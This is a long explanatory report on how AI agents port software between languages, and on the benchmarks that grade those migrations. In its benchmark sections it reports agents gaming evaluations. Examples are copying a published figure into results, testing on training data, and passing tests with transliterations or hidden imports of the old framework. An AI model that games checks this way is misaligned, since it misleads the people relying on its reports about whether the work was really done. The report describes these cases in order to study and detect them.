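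An engineer rejected the file, which copied a description from an internal service. The Rust version would have to call that service before launch, so the file was temporary code, and it would have gone out of date as soon as anyone edited the original. Comparing two outputs can show that they are the same today, but not whether the code that produced them is fit to release.

Anthropic kept a written record of such rejections, with the reasons and the correct fix, for later copies of Claude to read. In June Claude condensed about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited. One rule was to copy Python's behaviour exactly and never guess at it. Claude then reviewed the existing Rust code and found seven more places where it had guessed.

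In those seven places, Claude filled in something plausible instead of checking the Python code, which was available the whole time. Unlike a programmer without HMRC's notice, it had access to the facts, and a one-line rule was enough to make it check. The live comparison might not have exposed all seven, because a plausible guess can be right for every request in one week of traffic and wrong for a request the week after.

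The Python reference kept changing while the agents were copying it, because other engineers were still adding features. Anthropic added an automatic check that made anyone who changed the Python code deal with the Rust code as well. General traffic moved to Rust in September without a shutdown or a pause in new features. For requests from Claude Code customers, the median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 20 per cent.

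The outcome looks good, but the evidence comes from the company that did the work and also sells the model. 日本時事新聞 does not report how many differences customers found after the switch, so the result is hard to compare with Bun's 19 known regressions.

### An image library and a coding assistant

An old program can also serve as a reference without live traffic. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a port of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, to Rust. The port was meant to remove memory errors, which attackers can exploit by sending a deliberately damaged image.

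The library has only about 3,000 lines and suits differential testing very well, because decoding a picture has no side effects, gives the same result every time and takes almost no computing time to repeat. According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Google's Gemini model wrote the Rust code, and the team then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files to confirm that both versions produced bit-for-bit identical pictures.

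Real files are mostly well formed, so testing with them rarely shows what happens when an attacker sends a strange one. The team therefore also used fuzzing, the kind of random-input testing that Bun's team runs on its parsers. Over six days and 200 million runs, this exposed two faults, both in the old C code. One was a badly handled rare case in the decompression step. The other, introduced by an earlier patch, let the library write outside the memory set aside for it. Outside researchers later reported the second fault, now listed publicly as CVE-2026-26740, but by then Google had switched its own systems to the Rust version.

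Comparing pictures couldn't catch every error, because two versions can produce the same picture even if the library and the program calling it are written with different assumptions about which of them should release the memory afterwards. Engineers had to correct Gemini's handling of pointers, especially where existing C programs call the new Rust code. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also concludes that such translations still need human oversight. It mentions no difference that reached Google's users, and it is plausible that none did, since the library is small and has one clearly defined job.

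GitHub's Copilot runtime is much harder to compare in this way. It lets a coding agent edit files and run commands, so sending each live request through two versions could carry out the same edits and commands twice. Toub and the team instead ported it from TypeScript to Rust in stages. InfoQ reports that they used N-API, an interface that lets programs on Node.js, a common JavaScript platform, call compiled code. Each new Rust part could then work inside the old program while the rest stayed in TypeScript. Automated tests and human reviewers checked each stage.

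A staged port makes faults easier to locate because only one part has changed since the last working version, but it is weaker than shadowing at finding undocumented behaviour. Unless the team also compares outputs before each release, users will be the first to try the new part on inputs that the tests don't cover. The 128 pull requests were also large, totalling more than 800,000 lines, or about 6,250 each on average. A reviewer reading that much code is unlikely to notice that a list now comes out in a different order.

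GitHub (2026) told users in late August that the command-line version of Copilot had become significantly faster on the Rust runtime. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 of model use. A count of regressions, such as the one Sumner published for Bun, would be more useful than these figures for judging how much behaviour the port lost. Microsoft has since described a similar job. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that the team moved that product's runtime from Python to Rust while it was live.

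### Which quirks to keep

Comparing two versions can show that they differ, but not which one is right. In giflib, both faults that fuzzing exposed were in the old C code. If the team had treated that code as correct by definition, it would have had to reproduce a security hole.

Anthropic's rule of copying Python exactly takes the opposite approach, for good reasons. Someone designing the service today probably wouldn't send Claude `\ud83d\ude42` instead of an emoji. But customers have spent time adjusting their instructions until the replies suit them, and changing the text could undo some of that work. If the port keeps the quirk, the team can remove it later as a separate change. Any shift in the replies will then have one likely cause, whereas during a port it could have thousands. Sumner made the same choice with Bun. The drawback is that a port also copies bugs, such as the old mistake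 in Bun's overflow blocks.

Memory errors are the easiest exception to justify. Removing them was the reason for the giflib port, and legitimate users don't want a library that writes over other data. Some users may still notice the change. The old version might have displayed a damaged image well enough because the stray write happened to hit nothing important, while a stricter version might refuse to open it, much as Bun began to crash on damaged text files.

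Speed is also observable behaviour, and Anthropic changed it deliberately. A customer's program could in principle depend on slow replies, but keeping the delay for that customer would be absurd. So in practice, teams preserve any behaviour they can't show is harmless to change, except what they set out to fix.

Live traffic can help with the cases in between by showing how many requests a quirk affects. If it affects one request in three, changing it during a port is reckless. If it affects a handful of requests a month, all from two customers, the team can ask them whether they rely on it. A customer's program could still misread a reply without anyone at the service seeing it, but warning customers before the change gives them a chance to object.

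None of this helps with a mistake that both versions share. Suppose the wholesaler's old program charges £4.24 in VAT, using a method HMRC never agreed to. A faithful port also charges £4.24. Every invoice matches, so the error never appears in the list of differences.

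## Migrations that keep the behaviour and miss the purpose

An agent asked to migrate a program from C to Rust could return the C code unchanged. Every test would pass and a comparison on live requests would find no differences, but the program would still be in C.

### Why passing tests can't show that anything changed

When an agent fixes a bug, at least one test fails before the change and passes after it, which shows that the agent did something. A migration starts from a program whose tests already pass, so passing them afterwards doesn't show that the agent changed anything. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) states formally that if a test suite's expected answers come from running the original program, the original passes by construction, however many tests are added.

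Hong and colleagues set two conditions for a migration. The preservation condition is that the new program has the same observable behaviour as the old one. The migration condition is that the new language, framework or tool produces the program, and that the old one is gone from both the source code and the build. Behavioural tests check only preservation, so an evaluation that relies on them alone gives full marks even when no migration has been done. Hong and colleagues call this "blindness".

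A team would probably notice if its C code had not been translated at all, but it might miss a thin layer of Rust that passes every call to the old C code, because that version contains Rust, compiles and gives the right answers.

### Twenty migrations and three stages

Hong and colleagues built their benchmark from 20 open-source projects with 867,062 lines of code in all, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. Each project has to move to a new language, framework, platform or build tool. The agents get the original program, the tools for both versions and between 6 and 30 hours, but no internet access. Their instructions state requirements without listing any of the tests. The grading then has three stages:

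1. In the migration audit, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new source code and answers between five and ten questions about the project, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. It has to cite evidence for any failure, and one failure means a score of zero.
2. The fixed checks compare the new program's answers with answers recorded from the original. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 projects, and one wrong answer again means zero.
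3. Six coding agents then get an hour each to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. Five search an assigned area and one can look anywhere. Describing a difference isn't enough. The agent must write a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result must repeat three times.

A submission that passes the first two stages scores 0.4 + 0.6 × *s*/6, where *s* is the number of the six verifying agents that found no difference. If two agents find a difference, *s* is 4 and the score is 0.8. Hong and colleagues count a migration as accepted only if all six find no difference.

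### Where the 520 runs stopped

The 26 configurations came from eight models, four of which ran at several levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration attempted every project once.

| Kind of migration | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool, such as Maven to Gradle | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform, such as POSIX to WebAssembly | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
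| Framework, such as Vue to React | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language, such as C to Rust | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

Another 30 runs passed every fixed check but failed the audit. A benchmark that used only the fixed checks would therefore have accepted 118 submissions, about a quarter of which the audit rejected.

The opposite failure was much more common. In 252 runs, the agent carried out the migration but broke something, though often not much. Of the 340 submissions that passed the audit, 58 per cent passed at least 99 per cent of the checks, 26 per cent passed them all, and 18 submissions failed exactly one.

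Different models often failed the same check. Four models moved a web application from Vue to React, and each passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The old application redirects visitors from `/` to `/#/`, but the new versions left them at `/`, which Hong and colleagues say would break bookmarks and shared links. Five models moved PyCryptodome, an encryption library, to a new build tool, and each passed 380 of 381 checks. The package they built had an empty description, so its public download page would have been blank.

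Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* found a similar split on smaller jobs. In its 70 refactoring tasks, an agent has to reorganise code without changing what the code does. Models passed the tests on 65 to 75 per cent of tasks, but they met all the essential written criteria for the reorganisation on fewer, from under 35 per cent to 55 per cent. A common mistake was to move logic into a shared module but leave the old copy in place. The program still works, but a programmer who later fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other.

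### Rust that is still C

One of the 20 projects is cmark, the reference program for a standard version of the Markdown text format. The agents had to move its 22,619 lines of C to Rust. Five of the 26 attempts passed all 4,184 checks, but all five failed the audit.

These five submissions had no C left in the source or the build, and each passed seven of the eight audit questions. They failed the one that asked whether Rust was really the implementation, because the agents had transliterated the program, copying its structure statement by statement without adapting the design to Rust. In a submission by Claude Opus 5, the judge found the same hand-managed pointers as in the C, with the same names in the same order.

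Rust protects memory only if programmers use it in a particular way. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *C-to-Rust Fallacy* that every value in safe Rust has one variable as its owner, and the compiler rejects code that uses the value after its owner is gone. Unsafe code can bypass this check by using raw memory addresses, as in C.

Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, shows the difference with a function that reads a name from a network packet. Reduced to a single step, the three versions look like this:

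```
c = packet[n];                     // C
c = *packet.offset(n as isize);    // transliterated Rust
c = packet[n];                     // redesigned Rust
```

In the C and the transliterated Rust, `packet` is only an address. If the packet is 100 bytes long and `n` is 600, both versions read whatever is at that place in memory. The redesigned Rust line looks just like the C, but its `packet` is a slice, which stores the length along with the address, so the program stops instead. All three lines give the same answer whenever `n` is within the packet, so a test that uses valid packets can't distinguish them.

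Chen and colleagues measured how often automatic translation keeps a memory error. They ran 116 C programs with known errors, taken from a public test collection, through four translation tools, which produced 464 Rust programs. The original error was still there in 177 of these, even though people adopt Rust to avoid such errors. The tools date from 2023 to 2025 and two of them don't use language models, so the rate doesn't describe current agents.

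It isn't clear how much blame the agents deserve for cmark. Some unsafe code was unavoidable, because C programs call the library and pass it raw addresses. Hong and colleagues believe that moving cmark to Rust means redesigning how it handles memory. But the requirements they describe giving the agents concern which files to keep, how to run the build and how the behaviour will be compared. If nobody told the agents that the purpose was memory safety, they did what the request said and missed an implicit requirement, as a human contractor might have done. The experiment can't show whether this happened or the agents were unable to redesign the program, but repeating it with the purpose stated would help.

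### Differences that nobody thought to test

The verifying agents found a difference in 60 of the 88 submissions that passed both the audit and the fixed checks. Finding one took a median of 17 minutes.

ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, moved from one Go web framework, Gin, to another called chi. People can upload a package as part of a web form or as a plain file, and the server decides which it has received by looking at the request's `Content-Type` header. A form upload might have this one:

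```
Content-Type: multipart/form-data ; boundary=xyz
```

The original server cuts the value at the first space or semicolon, which leaves `multipart/form-data`. The new version cuts only at the semicolon, so it keeps any space before the semicolon and then sends the upload to the wrong function. Most programs don't put a space there, so their uploads work. The rule about spaces came from Gin, and the person who wrote the fixed checks didn't know it existed.

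The other case is go-yaml, a library for reading settings files in the YAML format, which moved from Go to Zig. The original recognises `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a date and time, because Go's standard library accepts a comma as well as a full stop before the fraction of a second. The Zig version treats it as a string. A program that sorts records by time could fail or put them in the wrong order, but only when the times are written with commas.

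In both cases, the agent reproduced what the project's own code did but lost something that a framework or library had done for it. Hyrum's law applies to inherited behaviours like these, though neither difference would matter to every user. Hong and colleagues exclude some kinds of difference. With cmark, for example, a verifying agent can't reject a submission over behaviour that the original also gets wrong.

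### Running the new program without the old framework

*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guards against fake migrations in a different way. Each of its 63 tasks involves moving a machine-learning project from PyTorch to JAX. In 45 tasks the project trains a model, and in the other 18 it runs one for users. The move requires restructuring the code, because a PyTorch model is usually an object that holds its own weights (the numbers it has learned), while JAX works with functions that receive the weights as an input.

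An agent could fake the migration by writing JAX code that secretly imports PyTorch and returns its outputs, which would match the original program's exactly. Feng and colleagues therefore grade each program on a machine that has neither PyTorch nor a network connection, so a hidden import fails as soon as the program tries to use it.

They also give partial credit:

reward = structure × (½ × numbers + ½ × behaviour)

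Each term runs from 0 to 1. "Structure" is the share of checks passed on the program's layout, its interface and its independence from PyTorch. It multiplies everything else, so a program that relies on PyTorch scores zero. "Numbers" measures how closely single calculations match the original's. "Behaviour" covers longer runs. In one check, a model trained with the new code must do about as well on unseen data as one trained with the old code. A run that takes more than about twice as long as the original scores zero on the checks it affects.

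Feng and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and agent software, running each three times. The best, Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode, scored 0.676. The researchers' own reference solution scored 0.980, so the tasks can be done. The best combination passed 92.7 per cent of the structural checks but scored only 0.670 on numbers and 0.741 on behaviour. Most of its loss therefore came from programs that had actually moved to JAX but no longer did quite the same thing.

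#### Making agents compare with the original

Every agent in that experiment had the PyTorch source and a graphics processor to run it, so any of them could have compared the PyTorch and JAX versions. Feng and colleagues wrote TwinHarness to make that comparison systematic. One agent looks for differences and decides what to repair, a second edits the JAX code, and a third runs the result and records for the next round which properties are confirmed, wrong or still unknown. None of the three can see the grader's tests or reference answers.

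| Claude Opus 5 in | Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ordinary | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Claude Code | TwinHarness | 0.662 | 0.723 |
| OpenCode | Ordinary | 0.676 | 0.628 |
| OpenCode | TwinHarness | 0.632 | 0.706 |

Nearly all the benefit came in the second round. When the agent in OpenCode carried on working without TwinHarness, it made 22 of the 63 tasks worse and 7 better. With TwinHarness, it made 2 worse and 11 better. Extra spending doesn't explain the result, since two further rounds of ordinary work in Claude Code cost about as much as TwinHarness and reached only about 0.66. The experiment doesn't show which part of TwinHarness is responsible. But the models were the same in each comparison, so some of the shortfall came from how they used the original program rather than from what they could write.

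Other evidence suggests that moving from PyTorch to JAX isn't always this hard. While developing XStack, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 move 12 projects without changing the hardware, and it passed 116 of 117 strict checks, including whether both versions computed the same gradients, the values that guide training. Feng's projects were different, so the 0.676 score applies to those 63 tasks under a three-hour limit, not to PyTorch-to-JAX work in general.

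The finished XStack benchmark shows why checking for a matching result isn't enough. Each project had to reproduce a published number, and AI judges rejected 56 of the 102 attempts that did. In 21 of the rejected attempts, the agent had rebuilt code it had been told to leave alone. Others had reached the number by invalid means. One agent had copied the published figure into its results beside its own, and another had tested its model on its training data.

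### How far to trust the numbers

The acceptance rate in SWE Refactor Bench is very low, at 5.4 per cent, and a good part of that is due to the scoring, which counts one failed check as heavily as breaking the whole program. A project has about 6,500 fixed checks on average. If an agent got each one right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, it would pass all 6,500 only about 52 per cent of the time. Real mistakes come in clusters, so the true effect is probably smaller.

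Hong and colleagues defend this standard by pointing out that somebody may depend on the behaviour behind any failed check. It is a fair standard for releasing a replacement, but the agents never learned which checks they had failed. A team doing a real migration would run its tests, see the wrong address or the empty description, and fix it. Bun's port failed 972 test files in its first full run and still shipped. The 5.4 per cent is therefore the rate at which agents deliver a finished replacement without feedback from the tests, and it is weak evidence of how many of these projects a team with agents could complete.

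Each configuration also attempted each project only once, which makes the ranking of configurations unreliable. Claude Opus 5 had five migrations accepted at its second-highest reasoning setting and three at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.0, 9.5 and 28.5 out of 100 at three consecutive settings. Totals over many runs are more reliable, and there Opus 5 was clearly ahead of the rest, with 16 of the 28 accepted migrations from 100 of the 520 runs.

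The audit holds up fairly well against human review. Two software researchers judged 156 of the submissions without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 140. The judge was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. On cmark, the judge and the human reviewer disagreed about only one submission, so the reviewer must have rejected at least four of the five transliterations. But because the reviewers used the same criteria as the judge, their agreement shows only that it applied the criteria consistently, not that the criteria were right.

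The result of the last stage depends heavily on which agents search for differences. Two of the six verifying agents ran on Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the submissions. The other four each found one in 22 to 26 per cent. Without the two Opus 5 agents, 46 migrations would have been accepted instead of 28. A better set of agents might accept fewer than 28.

Nobody produced an accepted migration for 13 of the 20 projects, and the benchmark has no reference solutions to show that one is possible. Each project was validated by running the original against its own recorded answers. This shows that the checks are consistent, but the original was bound to pass, as the paper's own argument implies. T2J-BENCH is stronger on this point because its reference solutions went through the same grading as the agents' work.

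Newer models have also appeared since August. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, on tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, the same as Opus 5, for $75 instead of $120. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another model that came too late for the benchmark as state of the art in software engineering. On a sample of 30 of Scale AI's refactoring tasks, Anthropic's Opus models went from under 20 per cent to 45 per cent in eight months. The best models of late 2026 would probably beat the August results, perhaps by a lot. That would not affect the argument about tests, because an unchanged program passes its own tests whichever model was supposed to change it.

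### Copying first and redesigning later

A zero for the five cmark transliterations is reasonable if they were the final product, but they would have been a good intermediate step. Six other attempts passed the audit, meaning the judge accepted them as real Rust implementations, but each failed at least one fixed check. These are small numbers from one project, but they suggest that keeping the behaviour is easier if the agent doesn't redesign the program at the same time.

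*LLM4C2Rust* (2026) describes the reasoning behind a two-step approach, in which programmers first produce unsafe Rust and then add safety measures. Sartakov applied it to iodine, a networking program of about 12,500 lines. A conventional tool called c2rust made the first version by converting the C mechanically, so the result behaved like the C and was no safer. An AI agent then rewrote the program one function at a time. After each change, the program had to compile and pass its tests before the agent could continue. If a test failed, the system traced the old and new functions to find where they diverged and told the agent.

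The main advantage, as with Anthropic's rule of copying Python exactly, is that any change in behaviour has only one likely cause. If the agent redesigns the program while porting it, a reviewer has to work out whether each difference was deliberate. For large systems, Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* similarly recommends replacing one subsystem at a time, matching the old output byte for byte, running the new part in production for a while, and only then reworking it to suit Rust.

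Making translated code idiomatic can take nearly as long as the translation itself. *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics language* (2026) reports that agents needed 10 hours to translate some C code into working but unidiomatic Rust, including tests and speed measurements. Converting the result to idiomatic Rust took them about another eight hours, plus a 40-minute session with a different agent. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) has agents write safe Rust from the start, and argues that safe Rust often requires substantially restructuring the C. If most of a program has to change anyway, a careful literal translation by an expensive model is partly wasted. Less is wasted when a conventional tool can produce the literal translation cheaply, as c2rust did for iodine.

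A greater danger is that the redesign never happens. Once the copy is in production and passes its tests, the remaining work brings no new features and risks breaking something. The tests can't show that the redesign is unfinished, because they pass with or without it. Bitfield Consulting expects the clean-up of Bun's unsafe code to take longer than the port did.

Sartakov deals with this by defining the end state in advance. No function may require its callers to use unsafe code, and functions must receive blocks of memory as slices rather than raw addresses. Three more rules cover shared data, functions that still use C's calling conventions, and C's own routines for text and memory. A team can count the functions that still break a rule to see how much of the redesign is left. That count would have been high for the cmark transliterations when they passed all 4,184 checks.

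Some migrations don't allow a faithful copy. A mechanical translation of ChartMuseum could have kept Gin's treatment of spaces only by keeping Gin or rewriting that part of Gin. Other migrations may need only a faithful copy. If a company leaves C because it can no longer hire C programmers, a transliteration into Rust at least gets it out of C, although the Rust programmers who inherit the code may find it unpleasant. The same transliteration achieves almost nothing if the company is leaving because attackers keep exploiting memory errors.

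## Reasons that the code does not record

The people who order a migration usually know why they want it, but often nobody knows why the old program contains a particular line. This becomes a problem when a translation has to do more than copy the old program.

### How reasons get lost

A program runs just as well without its reasons, so nothing breaks when people forget them. Suppose programmers find these oddities in two old systems:

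- The wholesaler's program replaces an empty postcode with a full stop. In 2009 an empty postcode crashed the label printer, and this was the fix. The company has since thrown the printer away.
- One customer pays £8.27 a metre for cable that costs everyone else £8.50. The price comes from a contract that ended in 2019, but nobody told the programmers.
- A bank's nightly run copies every balance before applying the day's corrections. A regulator once demanded a record of the uncorrected figures.

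The full stop, the price and the order of the nightly run look equally arbitrary in the code. But the full stop can be removed, the sales department should review the price, and nobody should reorder the nightly run without asking the bank's lawyers. A comment might once have pointed to ticket 812, but the company has replaced its ticket system and the programmer has retired. If an agent reordered the run to apply the corrections first, the final balances would be the same, so a test that checked only those balances would pass.

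### One lookup with two readings

Sometimes the right translation depends on the missing reason. RPG is a language for IBM's business computers. When an RPG program looks up a record and finds none, the fields keep the values from the last record it found. *AI RPG Migration Can Compile and Still Break Business Logic*, by a company that sells migrations, notes that some programs rely on these leftovers deliberately and others by accident. In simplified form:

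```
for each line in the order:
    look up the product     // if not found, discount keeps its old value
    charge the price less the discount
```

An order lists £100 of cable, which has a 10 per cent discount, and then a £20 plug, which has no record. The program charges £90 for the cable and £18 for the plug.

Perhaps the programmers left accessories without records so that they would share the discount of the product above them. Or perhaps somebody deleted the plug's record by mistake, and the wholesaler has been losing £2 a plug ever since. Old invoices can't settle which is right, because the price would be £18 in either case.

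A line-by-line copy also charges £18, without settling whether the discount was deliberate. But if the new program looks up all the products at once to save time, there is no previous lookup to leave a value behind, and the programmer has to decide what to charge. If the discount was deliberate, the new program needs a rule linking each accessory to the product above it. If it was a mistake, the program should charge £20 and report the missing record, unless the wholesaler decides to keep the discount for its customers' sake.

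### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding rather than the code. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has such a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

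According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know how each part of it corresponds to something in the world and can justify each part. When asked for a change, they can see which existing part the new demand resembles, and so where the change belongs.

One of his two examples is a compiler that one group wrote and another extended to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long design notes and personal advice from the first group. Several of its main proposals still ignored facilities that the notes discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the design. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made that structure useless.

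Naur also makes the stronger claim that no document could convey the theory. He thinks that recognising how a new demand resembles an old one is like recognising a face or a tune, and that nobody can reduce it to rules. He therefore says that a program dies when its team breaks up. It may still run for years, but its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considers it impossible to revive a program from its documents alone, and would rather let a new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

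### How well the argument holds up

Naur is surely right that programmers know more than they write down. The .NET team, for example, kept discovering unwritten conventions when an agent broke them. But Naur's own evidence is thin. He has no controlled experiments, though he complains that advocates of programming methods lack them.

The compiler example is better evidence that the documents didn't carry the missing knowledge than that no document could. The programmers who wrote the compiler rescued the design by giving advice, so they could express at least some of that knowledge once they had a specific proposal in front of them. Naur could reply that no document can answer every future question in advance, which is true but a smaller claim.

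His comparison with faces is also weaker now, because computers learn to recognise faces from examples without anyone writing the rules. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o conversations in which novice and expert maths tutors responded to children's mistakes, and it wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. New tutors who received those steps came closer to the experts' standard than those who received guidance based on interviews with experts. So a model can put into words some knowledge that experts struggle to explain. But GPT-4o had many examples of the same skill, whereas the £8.27 in the wholesaler's program is the only trace of a single decision.

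Recent successful ports don't test Naur's claim that programs die, because people who knew the programs were still working on them. Sumner, who ported Bun, had written its first version, and Anthropic's engineers were still adding features to the Messages API while Claude translated it. Systems in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, are closer to what Naur had in mind, because many of the people who wrote them have retired. OpenAI says nearly 40 per cent of banks still depend on COBOL, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). Naur's advice to start again would be risky for such a bank, since the old code may be the only record of many of its rules.

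Others now reject his view of documents altogether. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so a program's theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in code that anyone can inspect and run. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) favours keeping it in well-written prose. Both are good arguments for recording reasons from now on, but they don't help with the plug, because rerunning the old code only gives £18 again and nobody wrote down why.

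### Recovering the rules

Even when the reasons have gone, the code still contains the rules. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, tested whether models could extract those rules and build a new system from them. They constructed eight programs of 195 to 310 lines in COBOL and PL/SQL, a database language. Seven imitate a telephone company's systems and one a bank's. A domain expert, with AI help, listed the 12 to 15 rules that each replacement had to follow. Four agents then did the work:

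1. One read the old code and listed its rules, with the location of each rule, the data it used and how confident the agent was.
2. Another arranged the rules in a graph, with a node for each operation and the conditions that must hold before and after it.
3. Another wrote a Python version from the graph.
4. The last wrote tests from the graph, ran them and sent failures back for correction, up to three times.

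One program blocks orders from suspended accounts unless the customer wants to disconnect. This exception is only implicit in the COBOL, but the first agent found it. Ahmed and Galib say they have seen a real translation drop a similar exception that had been in use for fifteen years.

The graph captured 91.2 per cent of the expert's rules in the seven programs where extraction was measured. But the finished systems passed an average of only 19.4 per cent of the hidden tests with GPT-5.3-codex, 9.4 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 8.1 per cent with GPT-4o. Even with GPT-5.3-codex, the systems for five of the eight programs passed none.

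Ahmed and Galib acknowledge that eight programs are too few for strong claims. But even with the best-scoring model, the gap between finding the rules and passing the tests is about 72 percentage points.

### Why knowing the rules wasn't enough

Some of the gap comes from the hidden tests, which called the new program in a particular way. The agents never saw these tests, and a program that offered its functions in a different form failed all of them, however well it followed the rules. For one program, the corrections raised the score on the agents' own tests from 3 to 7 out of 11, while the score on the hidden tests stayed at zero. Fan and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when models translated whole classes.

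Other failures were real. Activating a telephone service takes several checks, each of which needs the result of the one before. The generated code had a correct function for each check but didn't connect them properly, so the program as a whole was again wrong. Corrections could also make the code worse. A contract-renewal program passed 91.7 per cent of the agents' own tests, but when the agents tried to fix the one failure, they broke the pricing and the program then passed none.

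The 91.2 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because only two of the seven graphs contained every rule on the expert's list. Code that followed any of the other five perfectly would still have lacked at least one rule.

The 19.4 per cent is also a poor guide to what a current agent would achieve, because the models are dated. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are from 2024, and GPT-5.3-codex is from early 2026. By late October, GPT-6 Astra was passing 67.7 per cent of the tests in Vals AI's migration benchmark, though on different programs. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass its COBOL tests, but considers preserving business logic and exact arithmetic the real test.

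Extraction is also improving. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) checked a written description of 15 COBOL programs totalling about 12,000 lines. They generated questions whose answers they could derive from the code, tried to answer them from the description, and corrected the description where its answers were missing or disagreed with the code. After eight rounds, the share of matching answers had risen from 63 to 94 per cent.

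That method takes every correct answer from the code, so its questions can cover what the program charges for a plug with no record, but not what the program should charge. Even with a perfect score, the wholesaler's programmer would still have two readings to choose between.

### A million lines a month

The Microsoft job advertisement that Arie van Deursen criticised came from Galen Hunt, who wanted to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. The target of a million lines per engineer per month works out at about 100 lines a minute over 20 eight-hour days. No engineer can read code at that speed, let alone ask why it is there. Four days later Hunt explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

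In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen lists what an organisation has to do before translating anything. It should separate the system into components that it can replace one at a time, make the code more uniform, and extend the tests to cover all the important business logic. It should be able to run old and new components side by side. It also needs people who understand what the system is supposed to do, because otherwise nobody can interpret a difference between the old and new results. He accepts that AI can help with some of this, but expects each step to take substantial effort.

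Optimists think AI has made old code cheap to understand. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that COBOL modernization projects stalled because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. It says Claude can now trace how data moves through a system and document workflows that nobody remembers, so a migration should take quarters instead of years. Investors took the idea seriously, and shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of this software, fell 13.2 per cent after the announcement, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline cost prohibitive COBOL modernization*.

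PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026) describes two attempts to modernise old software with AI. Cisco has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to see whether a team of two can rework 98 per cent of its old code in 24 months, though this is so far only a plan. Brazil's largest bank says AI has cut the time to migrate its mainframe batch systems by up to 70 per cent. The bank also validated every rule the AI extracted, which is closer to van Deursen's advice than to Hunt's target.

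The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic leaves regulatory requirements, business priorities and the choice of which scenarios to check by hand to the customer's COBOL engineers. But it says in the same article that the original developers retired years ago, taking their knowledge with them, and that engineers who can read COBOL get harder to find every quarter. AI can probably remove much of the remaining cost if a bank still has people who know why its nightly run copies the balances first. Otherwise, faster translation only means that the bank reaches that question sooner, with nobody there who can answer it.

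### Looking for reasons in commits, tickets and interviews

A company has other records besides its code. Programmers save their changes as commits, each with a short message, and discuss them in tickets and reviews. A model can read decades of this material, which no new employee would do.

In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched related messages, comments, tickets and reviews for the reasoning behind 63 commits from five open-source Java projects. They found a stated goal for 61 commits, but an explanation of why the change was needed for only 34. They found rejected alternatives for nine commits and constraints on the solution for none.

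In one case the commit message recorded only that the project was dropping support for a network feature. The reason, crashes on certain Android phones, was in two tickets. The researchers built a model-based tool to collect passages that give such reasons. It found 93.2 per cent of the sentences that people had marked as giving a goal, a need or an alternative, but people had marked only about half of the sentences it selected.

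So the main limit is what people wrote down, not the model's ability to find it. Some of the missing reasons may survive in emails and chats, which the study left out. But these projects discuss much of their work in public, and the researchers excluded large and mixed changes, where reasons are harder to trace, so a company's 30-year-old payroll system could easily have a worse record.

Models produce poorer results when given only the commits. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to describe the design decision behind each of 30 commits. One author reviewed the answers from Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four, and found that many stated what had changed but not why. Providing examples of good descriptions made the answers shorter but didn't add the reasons. Karan and colleagues expect better models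 to have the same trouble, because the information usually isn't in the commit.

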